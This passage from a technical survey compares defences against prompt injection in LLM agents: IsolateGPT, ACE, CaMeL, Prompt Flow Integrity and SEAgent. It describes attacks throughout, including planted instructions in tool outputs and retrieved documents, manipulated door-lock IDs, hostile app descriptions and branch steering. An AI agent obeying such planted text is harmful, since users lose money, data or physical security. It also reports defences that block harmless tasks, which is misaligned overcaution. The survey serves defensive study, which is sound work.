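To test whether isolation made the assistant less useful, Wu and colleagues ran 103 queries from benchmarks published by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. On queries that involved apps, the two systems answered equally well, scoring 100% on the single-app and multiple-app queries and 95% where apps had to collaborate. But most of these tasks were simple. In the multiple-app test, each of 26 apps typed one letter of the alphabet, and the assistant had to spell out a given string.

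IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer than VanillaGPT on 75.73% of the queries. That figure includes 42 queries that used no app at all, and the average times rose much more when several apps were involved:

| Type of query | Number of queries | VanillaGPT (seconds) | IsolateGPT (seconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 | 65.3 |
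| Several apps that collaborate | 21 | 24.7 | 49.3 |

Most of the extra time went into planning and retrieving memories inside the spokes. Each spoke's model has to read the list of functions that other apps offer in case it needs one. Wu and colleagues expect savings from shorter lists and from keeping spokes running between queries. On a sample of 10% of the queries, IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run. The timings exclude the time a user would take to respond to permission requests, because the test system granted every permission automatically.

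### What process isolation secures, and the problem of free text

Process isolation prevents an app from reading another app's memory, changing its instructions or calling its functions directly. The model in an app's spoke has only that app's description in its context, so other apps' descriptions cannot conflict with it there, although the hub's planner still reads all the descriptions together. The isolation between spokes holds even if hostile text completely controls the model inside one of them, because the host's kernel enforces it without interpreting any text.

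The protection weakens when two apps have to cooperate. A conventional program processes messages from other processes with fixed code, so a string in a message remains data unless the code has a flaw. In IsolateGPT, the receiving operator passes the string to a language model, which may follow it as an instruction. The operator can check that the message came through the hub and that it is a string, as the format requires, but not whether the string contains a file name or an order to do something else. The drive app can therefore become a confused deputy for the mail app even if both processes remain isolated.

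OpenSSH's privileged parent avoids this problem because its child can make only a few precisely defined requests. IsolateGPT's formats are almost as strict for dates and numbers, but much of what people want from an assistant is ordinary prose, and for prose the design relies on the user to tell good messages from bad.

Users may not do this well. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study with 205 participants, found that people often gave agents too much or too little access. The team, which includes all the designers of IsolateGPT, also argues that prompting users at every access is impractical because agents use so many pieces of data. They built a model that predicts a user's choices from the user's past decisions and those of similar people, and it was right 85.1% of the time. Such a prediction can indicate what a user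 normally shares with a travel app, but not whether the user's request or a planted sentence led to a particular access.

Other designs enforce limits where actions are easier to check. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *ceLLMate* confines browser agents at the level of web requests instead of clicks and keystrokes, because any change to a website's data must eventually reach the site in a web request. The same survey describes a sandbox that groups an agent's actions into units that the sandbox can undo. This helps with changed files but not with sent emails, which no sandbox can recall.

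### Later tests by other groups

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests IsolateGPT and other defences on three prompt-injection benchmarks. On average, 0.12% of attacks succeeded against IsolateGPT, compared with 23.69% against an unprotected agent using GPT-4o. But IsolateGPT was also one of the two defences that most reduced the agent's usefulness. The attacks came only through tool results, and the researchers assumed that tool descriptions and the agent's memory were trustworthy, so the test did not cover every route an attack could take to the hub's planner.

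In a 2026 study, Ji and colleagues tested one of those other routes. Many agents search a store of documents and add relevant passages to the model's context, and the researchers put hostile instructions in such passages. When the hub read them, between 43% and 55% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm. Attacks aimed at financial harm succeeded slightly more often than they did against an agent with no protection. The hub does not isolate the retrieved text from the model that makes the plan.

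When a spoke read the passages instead, between 3% and 6% of the attacks succeeded. They succeeded because IsolateGPT did not thoroughly check the permissions of spokes that the hub creates for intermediate steps of a longer plan. In one demonstration, such a spoke opened the front door of a house without triggering a warning.

The failure in the intermediate spokes is more serious for IsolateGPT than the failure in the hub, because the design was meant to stop hostile content that enters in one step from triggering another tool. Wu and colleagues assumed that the hub works from vetted descriptions and data, so a hub that reads hostile documents violates that assumption. The assumption is hard to maintain, however, because the hub's memory stores and summarizes conversations with the apps, and the planner uses those summaries for later requests.

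Ji and colleagues also repeated the comparison of usefulness on API-Bank, a benchmark with 52 more realistic tools. Correctness here is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the right answer, and a false positive is a harmless task that the system flags as an attack:

| Tools per task | Correctness, unprotected agent | Correctness, IsolateGPT | False positives, IsolateGPT | Time, unprotected agent (seconds) | Time, IsolateGPT (seconds) |
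|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70.33% | 53.95% | 5.26% | 10.8 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 79.27% | 37.32% | 18.31% | 10.4 | 34.1 |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 37.25% | 5.88% | 15.5 | 64.4 |

The researchers summarize the loss as a drop of up to 34% in task success, with up to 20% false positives. The 34% figure matches the gap, in percentage points, between IsolateGPT and their own system, SEAgent. Compared with the unprotected agent, the largest loss is about 42 points. False positives probably explain only part of that loss, since they affected fewer than a fifth of the two-tool tasks. Wu and colleagues found equal scores, but these results show how little the letter-typing tasks demanded of the system, so the two findings do not really conflict.

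### Attacks on the planner and on combined answers

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) revisits the two ride-hailing apps from the first case study and identifies three ways one can interfere with the other.

One attack used the malicious app's description. The planner read it alongside the competitor's and left the competitor out of the plan, so the user saw only one fare and had no sign that anything was missing. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted the descriptions, so their design would not be expected to stop this attack. Yet their threat model also includes apps that users install from outside the official store, and those apps' descriptions may be unvetted.

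The other two attacks used the text that the app returned. In one, the assistant stopped before calling the competitor and gave the user a vague error message. In the other, it reported an inflated fare for the competitor. IsolateGPT had prevented this same harm in its designers' own test, where the hostile instruction stayed in the malicious app's spoke, but in this attack the instruction was in the app's answer, which went to a model that was combining both apps' answers.

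The two papers disagree about where that model runs. Li, Mallick and colleagues place it in the hub, as an "execution manager" that reads each app's output and picks the next step. Wu and colleagues say that the hub's operator contains no model and that a vanilla spoke combines the outputs. Either way, a model has to read text from both apps in one context to compare them, which brings back, on a small scale, the sharing that separate processes were meant to end. These attacks fall within IsolateGPT's stated scope because one app changes the result of another. Li, Mallick and colleagues demonstrate each attack on an example but do not measure how often it works.

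### ACE: making the plan before reading any app's text

The same team proposes a remedy, ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute), which keeps the apps' text away from the model that makes the plan. ACE works in three phases.

In the first, a model receives only the user's request. It invents the "abstract apps" that the task would need, each with a description and input and output types, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python for using them. For a request to summarize a document, it might invent a document loader and a text summarizer. Because the model receives no information about the installed apps, their descriptions can't influence the order of steps.

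In the second phase, ACE looks for installed apps that can do the work of the abstract ones. It filters the installed apps by how similar their descriptions are to those of the abstract apps, and then a model judges each remaining pair separately. Since the model never compares two installed apps side by side, one app's description cannot be used to get another excluded. If several sets of apps would work, ACE applies least privilege and prefers a set whose privileges, such as network or file access, are a strict subset of another's.

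Before anything runs, ACE also checks where data would go. Each app and piece of data has a security class, and data of class c₁ may flow to a destination of class c₂ only if

c₁ ⊑ c₂

where ⊑ means "may flow into". If a plan would pass bank details to an email app with clearance only for personal data, ACE rejects it. The check follows data through loops too, where a secret loaded at the end of one pass could leak at the start of the next. It depends on correct labels, which the user has to supply for the data sources and the request.

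In the third phase, each app runs in its own container, an isolated environment with only the privileges the app needs. A separate program follows the fixed plan and treats each app's output as a value of the declared type. ACE never puts that output into the context of a model that could choose further steps.

All three attacks on IsolateGPT failed against ACE, as did all 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent. With its best combination of models, ACE chose the right apps and ran them without error in 75.2% of the benchmark's cases. Most failures occurred in the matching phase, when ACE could not match an abstract app to the correct installed one.

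Tool matching was a much bigger obstacle in a later test. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) built an agent that could plan with either ACE-style abstract tools or the descriptions of the installed tools. On the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging work, it completed 14.1% with abstract tools and 53.0% with the real descriptions. About 75% of the runs with abstract tools ended because the system could not match an abstract tool to an installed one. The experiment used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and a stronger one might match more tools.

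At most 0.4% of attacks succeeded in either mode. The attacks came through tool outputs, so they did not test the abstract mode's purpose, which is to protect against hostile tool descriptions. The results suggest that most of the protection against planted text in outputs comes from fixing the plan in advance, which both modes do. However, a fixed plan prevents the agent from changing its approach when a tool returns something unexpected.

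Girrens and Wang also point out that a fixed plan does not control the values that pass through it. An agent may follow every planned step for paying an invoice and still send the money to an account number that an attacker wrote on the invoice. In the report task, a fixed plan would keep the outsider from adding a second email. But the plan has to take the name of the requested file from the message, which also contains the outsider's sentence, so the agent could still pick the wrong file. A check on data classes would not help if the report and the wrong file carry the same label.

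## CaMeL: a privileged planner and an unprivileged reader

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan in advance, as ACE does, but also tracks each value that passes through the plan. Like OpenSSH, it uses privilege separation, with one part handling untrusted input and another holding the authority. In CaMeL, each part has its own language model.

The idea of using two models comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In that design, a privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, because planted text might take control of it. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them.

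Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and displays it at the privileged model's request. The privileged model has handled only the two variable names, so nothing in the email can influence it. The controller may show the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if software can verify that answer, for example when it is a choice from a fixed list of categories.

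Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and one mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A stranger could also persuade the user to paste hostile text into a request.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, describe another weakness in Willison's pattern in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address and the document's name are in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and planted text there can make it return someone else's address. Willison accepted that this was a flaw in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

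### A program with labels on its values

CaMeL's privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program can call the quarantined model like any other function, and it specifies the type of answer it needs, such as an email address. For the report task from the earlier sections, the program might look like this:

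```python
message = get_last_message()
title = query_quarantined_llm(
    f"Name the report that this message requests: {message}",
    output_schema=str,
)
report = find_file(title)
send_email(recipient=message.sender, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter gives every value two labels, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. One lists the value's sources, and the other lists its permitted readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they differ from the capabilities that Hardy proposed. Holding one of Hardy's capabilities authorizes an action, whereas CaMeL's are tags that a separate policy consults. A value computed from untrusted data counts as untrusted too. In the report task, the labels could be:

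| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | The mail tool | The user and the sender |
| `title` | The message, through the quarantined model | The user and the sender |
| `report` | The drive, searched with `title` | Everyone with access to the file |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the policy for that tool. A policy is a short Python function that receives the call's arguments with their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For example, one of CaMeL's policies allows a password change only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A policy for email could allow the program to send file d to recipient r only if

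r ∈ R(d)

where R(d) is the set of people who may read d. When a policy denies a call, CaMeL can ask the user to confirm it, as *PolicySniff* (2026) notes.

As with ACE, the outsider's sentence cannot add a second email, but it may still lead to the wrong file, here by changing the title the quarantined model returns. It cannot redirect the email, because the address comes from the message's sender field, not its text.

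The policy's effect depends on which of the two files the user has already shared with the sender. If the user has shared only the report, the policy lets it through and stops the wrong file. If the user has shared neither, the policy stops both, and the user has to look at the file's name and decide. If the user has shared both, the wrong file may go out, but only to someone who could already open it.

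### What the fixed program guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can follow only a program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. The guarantee holds even if the quarantined model obeys every planted instruction, because it has no tools and the privileged model never reads its answers.

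The guarantee does not cover the quality of the program, which can be wrong if the privileged model misunderstands the request. CaMeL also trusts tool descriptions, so it lacks ACE's protection against an app with a hostile description.

Untrusted data can also determine which branch of the program runs. This matters little if the program has few branches, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an extreme case in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose the agent's actions. Although every possible action was already in the original program, an attack succeeded when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policies.

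The guarantee also covers only one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents and showed that untrusted text from one agent could enter the request that another agent treated as coming from its user. Their remedy is to send such text through a separate data channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read.

### The front-door objection

Ji and colleagues, whose household test of AIOS was described earlier, also tested CaMeL in a smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL wrote a correct program to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message, and the program passed the attacker's ID to the door tool. Ji and colleagues conclude that attackers can bypass CaMeL by manipulating arguments.

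Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues had identified this weakness in Willison's pattern, and CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to address it. Ji and colleagues mention no policy for the door tool in their account of the test. A rule like the one for passwords would have denied the call, because the ID came from a message.

However, the same rule would also deny the daughter's real ID. Both IDs come from the same message and have the same labels, which record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. CaMeL could ask the owner to confirm, but this helps only if the owner can recognize the daughter's ID.

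A better policy would check the ID itself. Policies receive the arguments as well as the labels, so this one could compare the ID with the owner's list of family members. It would accept the daughter's ID and reject the attacker's. The list would not cover a new guest whose ID appears only in the message, so the owner would have to verify that ID some other way.

The objection is therefore right about the fixed program, but it does not show that the full design fails. It does show that the design depends heavily on whoever writes the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain these policies, and that they may start approving everything if they are often asked for confirmation.

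A good policy can also fail if the labels are wrong, and Garby and colleagues found several ways for this to happen:

- CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. If the program tests a secret and skips a branch, a variable that the branch would have changed can reveal the result while its label still says "public".
- When a program fails, CaMeL asks for a new one, and the loop that does this runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret bit by bit.
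- Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of fixed text can make the interpreter treat the result as trusted.

CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks how conditions influence later values, and its interpreter blocks one timing channel by giving programs no access to a clock. According to *PolicySniff*, these measures address the indirect leaks that CaMeL's designers presented. Leaks through skipped branches are harder to prevent, because a monitor that only observes a program as it runs cannot label an assignment that never happens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists side channels, trust in the initial prompt, and possible output manipulation among the design's gaps.

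### Tests on AgentDojo

Most evidence about CaMeL comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that measures both how useful an agent is and how well it resists prompt injection. Its 97 user tasks, which Girrens and Wang also used, include paying a bill and counting the day's appointments. In the security tests, the data that tools return contains planted instructions, such as one to send money to an attacker. Pairing user tasks with attackers' goals gave 629 test cases in the first version and 949 in a later one.

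Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The designers avoided using a language model for this because a planted instruction might influence that model too.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare CaMeL with an undefended agent, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
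|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Undefended | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack. Under attack, the two agents completed about the same share of tasks, because the planted instructions often derailed the undefended one. The scores are not fully comparable, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured the undefended agent themselves but used the CaMeL scores its designers reported, which they could not fully reproduce.

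Other groups have run CaMeL's released code, with varying task completion results. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there were no attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

Nikolaou and colleagues' results also show two reasons for failure. They compared CaMeL with CaMeLoT, their extension of it, which checks a program before any tool runs. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a program that did not do what the user wanted, and a better planner might fix many of these. In another 17, both systems blocked the program for breaking a policy, although the test contained no attacks. A better planner would help there only if it could find a permitted way to do the task.

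Garby and colleagues measured how CaMeL's policies affect task completion by running it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. In the attack runs that finished, one attack in 240 succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them.

The policies could matter in only 47 of the 144 pairings of a task and an attack. In the other 97, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so the fixed program was enough to stop it. This is partly why the policies seem, on these numbers, to prevent very little despite their large drawbacks. AgentDojo's standard attacks are also fixed texts that nobody adapted to CaMeL, so the low success rate without policies doesn't show that the quarantined model would resist an attacker who aimed at a particular argument, as in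 the front-door test.

An agent can complete some of the lost tasks if its planner can make exceptions. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, whose planner can "endorse" an untrusted value before reading any outside data. For instance, if the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the planner's program can allow the payment details from that file to reach the payment tool. With its checks on, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs using GPT-5.2.

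Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's designers had seen an attack succeed in the same situation and considered it outside their threat model. Labels cannot distinguish a real bill from a false one if both arrive in the same file and the user has told the agent to pay whatever bill is in it.

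How much CaMeL reduces task completion also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues used five models to run teams of CaMeL agents on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. They switched the policies off, so the results reflect only the effect of fixing the program in advance. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

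The stronger models also resisted more attacks without CaMeL. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against undefended GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The benchmark can therefore no longer show much benefit from CaMeL for the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero does not mean GPT-5.5 is immune, since participants in a large public competition found attacks that worked against every frontier model tested. CaMeL's guarantee, by contrast, does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is.

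CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a forbidden call near the end can stop a task after earlier steps have taken effect. CaMeLoT can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies fully before the program runs. The other six depend on facts available only at run time, such as who has access to a file. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It can send a rejected program back to the planner with an example of what would go wrong.

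### Prompt Flow Integrity

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) similarly divides an agent into a trusted agent that works with trusted data and an untrusted agent that processes everything else. When a tool returns untrusted data, the trusted agent receives only an ID for it, much like the variable names in Willison's proposal. The untrusted agent has restricted privileges, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools.

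The third part of the design, a set of guardrails, checks for two kinds of unsafe flow. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted data becomes an argument of a privileged tool, as in the front-door test. In an unsafe control flow, untrusted data determines what the agent does next, which can happen even without a planted command. For example, if a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, the agent may find a fake guide and run whatever it recommends.

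Kim and colleagues score agents by the share of tasks they complete while resisting attacks. On AgentDojo, the score rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67% with Prompt Flow Integrity. On AgentBench OS, where agents operate a computer through commands, it rose from 2.63% to 67.79%. No attacks succeeded against Prompt Flow Integrity on either benchmark. Because the score also depends on security, it is not directly comparable with CaMeL's task completion.

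### Tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads

The installation guide is a problem for any design that plans before reading. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests into three categories by how much they leave open. In a fully specified request, the user gives both the action and its details, so CaMeL can take everything important from trusted text. In a "param-open" request, such as the report task, the user names the action but the details come from something the agent reads. The fixed program still works, but safety depends on the policies. In an "action-open" request, the user tells the agent to do whatever a message or document says, so the planner has nothing to base a useful program on. Ma and colleagues observe that people's requests are usually of the latter two kinds.

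*AgentDyn* (2026) tests this limit with 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. All of them require the agent to revise its plan as it goes, and they include helpful third-party instructions that the agent needs to follow. *AgentDyn* reports a severe drop in task completion for CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to controlling a computer through its screen, even though each click depends on what the screen shows. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice that covers the page. As the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined call checks whether an expected condition is true, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These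 programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues ran the adapted CaMeL with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. It completed 28.4% of them on the first attempt and 56.9% in at least one of five attempts. Reaching the second rate in practice would require a way to recognize the successful attempt. This is harder outside a benchmark, where a failed attempt may also have already changed files.

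Fides, a related design, has the planner choose one action at a time and hides untrusted results from it. On a set of 60 OSWorld tasks, Fides completed about as many as CaMeL within five attempts. But it calls the planner at every step with the full history, and Foerster and colleagues put its token overhead at 29.6 times the undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

Branches in the program give an attacker more ways to influence the agent. A web page cannot add an action to the program, but it can mislead the vision model about what is on the screen and so influence which branch runs or where the agent clicks. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, a deceptive advertisement could send the agent to a website the attacker chose. They tried comparing the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to verify the answer,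 but attacks got past both checks.

CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the tool calls contain so little information about the action. A call to `send_email` includes a recipient that a policy can check, but a click has only coordinates, and the same click could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues left the policies out for this reason and suggest translating clicks into meaningful actions as future work.

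## SEAgent: mandatory rules on information flow

Ji and colleagues, who carried out the smart-home attacks on AIOS, IsolateGPT and CaMeL, also designed SEAgent. CaMeL tracks values through one agent's fixed program, while SEAgent lets agents plan as they go. SEAgent tracks how information reaches a tool and blocks the tool call if the route matches a forbidden pattern. The rules are outside the models and no agent can change them, so SEAgent is a form of mandatory access control.

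### Privilege escalation as an excess over the task

In an operating system, privilege escalation usually means that a program gains rights it should not have. Ji and colleagues define it for agents by reference to the user's request. If A*(q) is the smallest set of actions that completes the request q, an action a is privilege escalation when

a ∉ A*(q)

This makes least privilege a test of each individual action. In the report task, the minimal set includes sending the requested report but not sending the outsider's file, although both actions use the same tools.

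Only an oracle would know this set, because it depends on what the user meant and, in the report task, on a message the user may not have read. Siu and colleagues also define security through oracles, a technique from cryptography in which designers describe an ideal function and judge real protocols against it. Their oracles identify which input led to an action, where that input came from and whether the action serves the task. A second language model can estimate whether the action serves the task, but its judgments may be inconsistent or manipulated by hostile input. Hand-written policies avoid that weakness but work poorly when permissions depend on context.

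SEAgent relies on hand-written policies that list the information flows the designers consider dangerous. The policies do not estimate A*(q), so they can block an action that the task needs or allow one that it does not need.

### The graph and its labels

When a user makes a request, SEAgent starts a graph with one node for the user, one for the first agent and an arrow between them. Each tool call adds a node that stores the call's arguments, with an arrow to it from the agent, and the result adds an arrow back to the agent. Messages between agents also add arrows, as do passages retrieved from a database. The graph shows where information could have gone, but not whether a model acted on it.

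The rules refer to labels on the nodes:

| Label | Values | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Object (what a tool acts on) | Local, external, physical | Tools |
| Action | Read, write, execute | Tools |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | Tools |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Tools, agents, databases |
| Privacy | General, personal | Tools, databases |

The privacy and integrity labels derive from two classic models. The Bell-LaPadula model protects secrets with two rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies them to an agent with a file system and an email tool. "No read up" means the agent can read only files at or below its own clearance. "No write down" means it can send email only to people whose clearance is at least as high as its own. The Biba model protects integrity by keeping less trustworthy data from influencing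 more trustworthy data. The low-water mark is one of its policies.

SEAgent borrows the concerns of these models but not their ordered levels. Its rules check whether a label has a certain value rather than comparing the sender's clearance with the recipient's. It also labels tools rather than individual pieces of data, so an email from the user's employer and one from a stranger carry the same label.

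### How a rule works

The policy language follows that of SELinux, which adds mandatory access control to Linux. Each policy has a goal (allow, deny or ask the user), a path through the graph and a rule about the labels on that path. The policy that protects the door lock in the household test looks like this:

```
Goal: deny
Path: agent:$X -> * -> tool:$Y
Rule: X.integrity == "UNFILTERED" AND Y.sensitivity != "LOW"
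```

The asterisk is a wildcard. The search agent came from an unverified source and the lock tool is highly sensitive, so the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the lock tool matches the rule, and SEAgent denies the call.

Ji and colleagues used three other policies in their tests, all of which deny the call:

- Unfiltered results from an external tool may not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
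- Highly sensitive personal data may not lead to a call to the email tool.
- Passages from an unfiltered database may not lead to a call to any tool above low sensitivity.

Before each tool call, a decision engine sorts the policies so that those with more specific paths come first. The first policy whose path and rule both match decides the outcome, so a narrow exception can override a broad prohibition. If no policy matches, the engine allows the call. In FORGE, which Palumbo and colleagues built, any denial instead overrides every permission. A careless exception does less damage there, but whoever writes a broad prohibition has to include its exceptions in it.

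When the goal is "ask", SEAgent shows the user the path and a short description of the policy. The user can refuse (the default), allow the call once, or always allow the pattern. The last choice adds a permanent rule that ranks above the general ones. Strict mandatory access control would leave that choice to an administrator, so SEAgent's rules are mandatory for the agents but not for the user. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a different division of authority, enforced at the level of the host's operating system. Agents write some of the rules but cannot weaken any that come from a higher authority.

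### Two messages with instructions in them

Ji and colleagues illustrate the design with a user who asks an agent to read a new text message. The message contains an outsider's instruction to get the device's settings agent to remove an app. The first agent passes this on, and the settings agent tries to call the uninstall tool. SEAgent adds the call to the graph, finds a forbidden path and stops the tool before it runs, so neither agent has to recognize that the instruction is hostile.

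Here the information passes through two agents, and the algorithm printed in the paper would not match this path to the policy on external results. The algorithm compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of nodes, so one wildcard stands for exactly one agent. Ji and colleagues write that wildcards cover indirect routes, and their released software may let one wildcard stand for several nodes. If it does not, text from a hostile web page could reach a sensitive tool by passing through two trusted agents.

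*SafeFlow* (2026) describes a similar system that tracks seven labels through teams of agents. In tests, attack success rose from 12.7% to 22.8% when only three of those labels passed from one agent to another.

In the report task, SEAgent would block both the outsider's file and the requested report. For AgentDojo, Ji and colleagues labeled the tool for reading mail as external and unfiltered, and sending email as an execute action of moderate sensitivity. The policy on external results therefore denies any email that the agent tries to send after reading the message. This applies to the file and the report alike, because both take the same path from the message through the agent to the email tool.

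Changing the policy's goal to "ask" would help only if the user could tell the two emails apart. The prompt shows the same path for both, and the file's name is in the call's arguments, which Ji and colleagues do not list as part of the prompt. If the user chose to always allow the pattern, and the new rule recorded only the path, SEAgent would also let an outsider's file through later.

SEAgent's policy language can test arguments against a fixed text pattern, for example to accept only recipients with a company address. Ji and colleagues mostly avoid such tests because attackers can manipulate arguments. SEAgent's four policies cannot distinguish an address the user typed from one that arrived in a message, whereas CaMeL's policies can.

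### Clearing the context between requests

Once an agent has read one web page, the policy on external results covers all its later actions. This is label creep, in which labels accumulate until they restrict most of a system's work. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents, without using a language model. Each simulated agent kept the most sensitive label it had encountered, and the researchers counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

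Direct links between agents reduced this share, because sensitive information no longer passed through intermediaries. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also reduced it. But the labels still spread in the best layout, where every agent could communicate directly with exactly the agents it needed to reach. Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification, a controlled way to lower a label.

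SEAgent limits label creep by clearing both the graph and the agents' contexts after each round (the work on one user request). If it kept both, a web search in one round would cause a false alarm by blocking an unrelated request for a photo in the next. Clearing only the graph would be unsafe because a search result left in an agent's context could contain an instruction to share the user's location at the next request. The new graph would not show the instruction's source.

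Later requests often depend on earlier ones, so a component called SEMemory restores the relevant entries from earlier in the session. It stores every user request and tool result with a number and its origin. A language model reads the new request and the stored entries, and returns only the numbers of the relevant ones. SEMemory then copies those entries into the agent's context and adds their origins to the new graph. In the report task, if a second user request depended on the message, SEMemory would restore the message with an arrow from the mail tool, and the same policies would apply.

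Ji and colleagues argue that this adds no new way to attack. The memory model cannot rewrite an entry or hide its origin, so restoring a hostile message is equivalent to receiving it again. The argument is sound for entries the model selects, but it does not cover entries the model leaves out. The model reads hostile text while selecting entries, so a planted instruction might cause it to omit a restriction the user set earlier.

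### The designers' tests

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's protection against planted text on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, which they extended with hostile database passages. Attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded in 39.14% of AgentDojo's cases and in 7% to 80% of InjecAgent's, depending on the category. No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on either benchmark.

The InjecAgent tests also measured how often a policy stopped a call. These rates were close to the attack success rates for the unprotected agent. For instance, policies intervened in 50.00% of attempts to steal financial data, and 46.08% of such attempts succeeded against the unprotected agent. The model was therefore about as easy to mislead as before, and the rules stopped the attacks. Because the rules never examine wording, rewording the planted text would not defeat them, but an attacker could look for a path they do not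 cover.

The paper does not report how many harmless tasks the agent could still complete on AgentDojo. This is a serious gap, because a defence can stop attacks by blocking most of the agent's work. In an example from *AgentBouncer* (2026), a filter called LlamaGuard-Tool avoided an attack only because it had refused 31 of 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the harmful one.

Results from Palumbo and colleagues suggest how much such rules might reduce task completion. They ran AgentDojo using GPT-4o with the policy from Fides, which forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the context and restricts where confidential data may go. Without attacks, task completion fell from 79.0% to 32.2%. With a finer policy, which checks whether the user asked for an action's effect and where its target came from, the agent completed 57.3% of tasks. The share of successful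 attacks fell from 25.2% to 1.5% with the Fides policy and to 1.7% with the finer one. SEAgent's policy on external results resembles the Fides policy, but it applies only to some tools.

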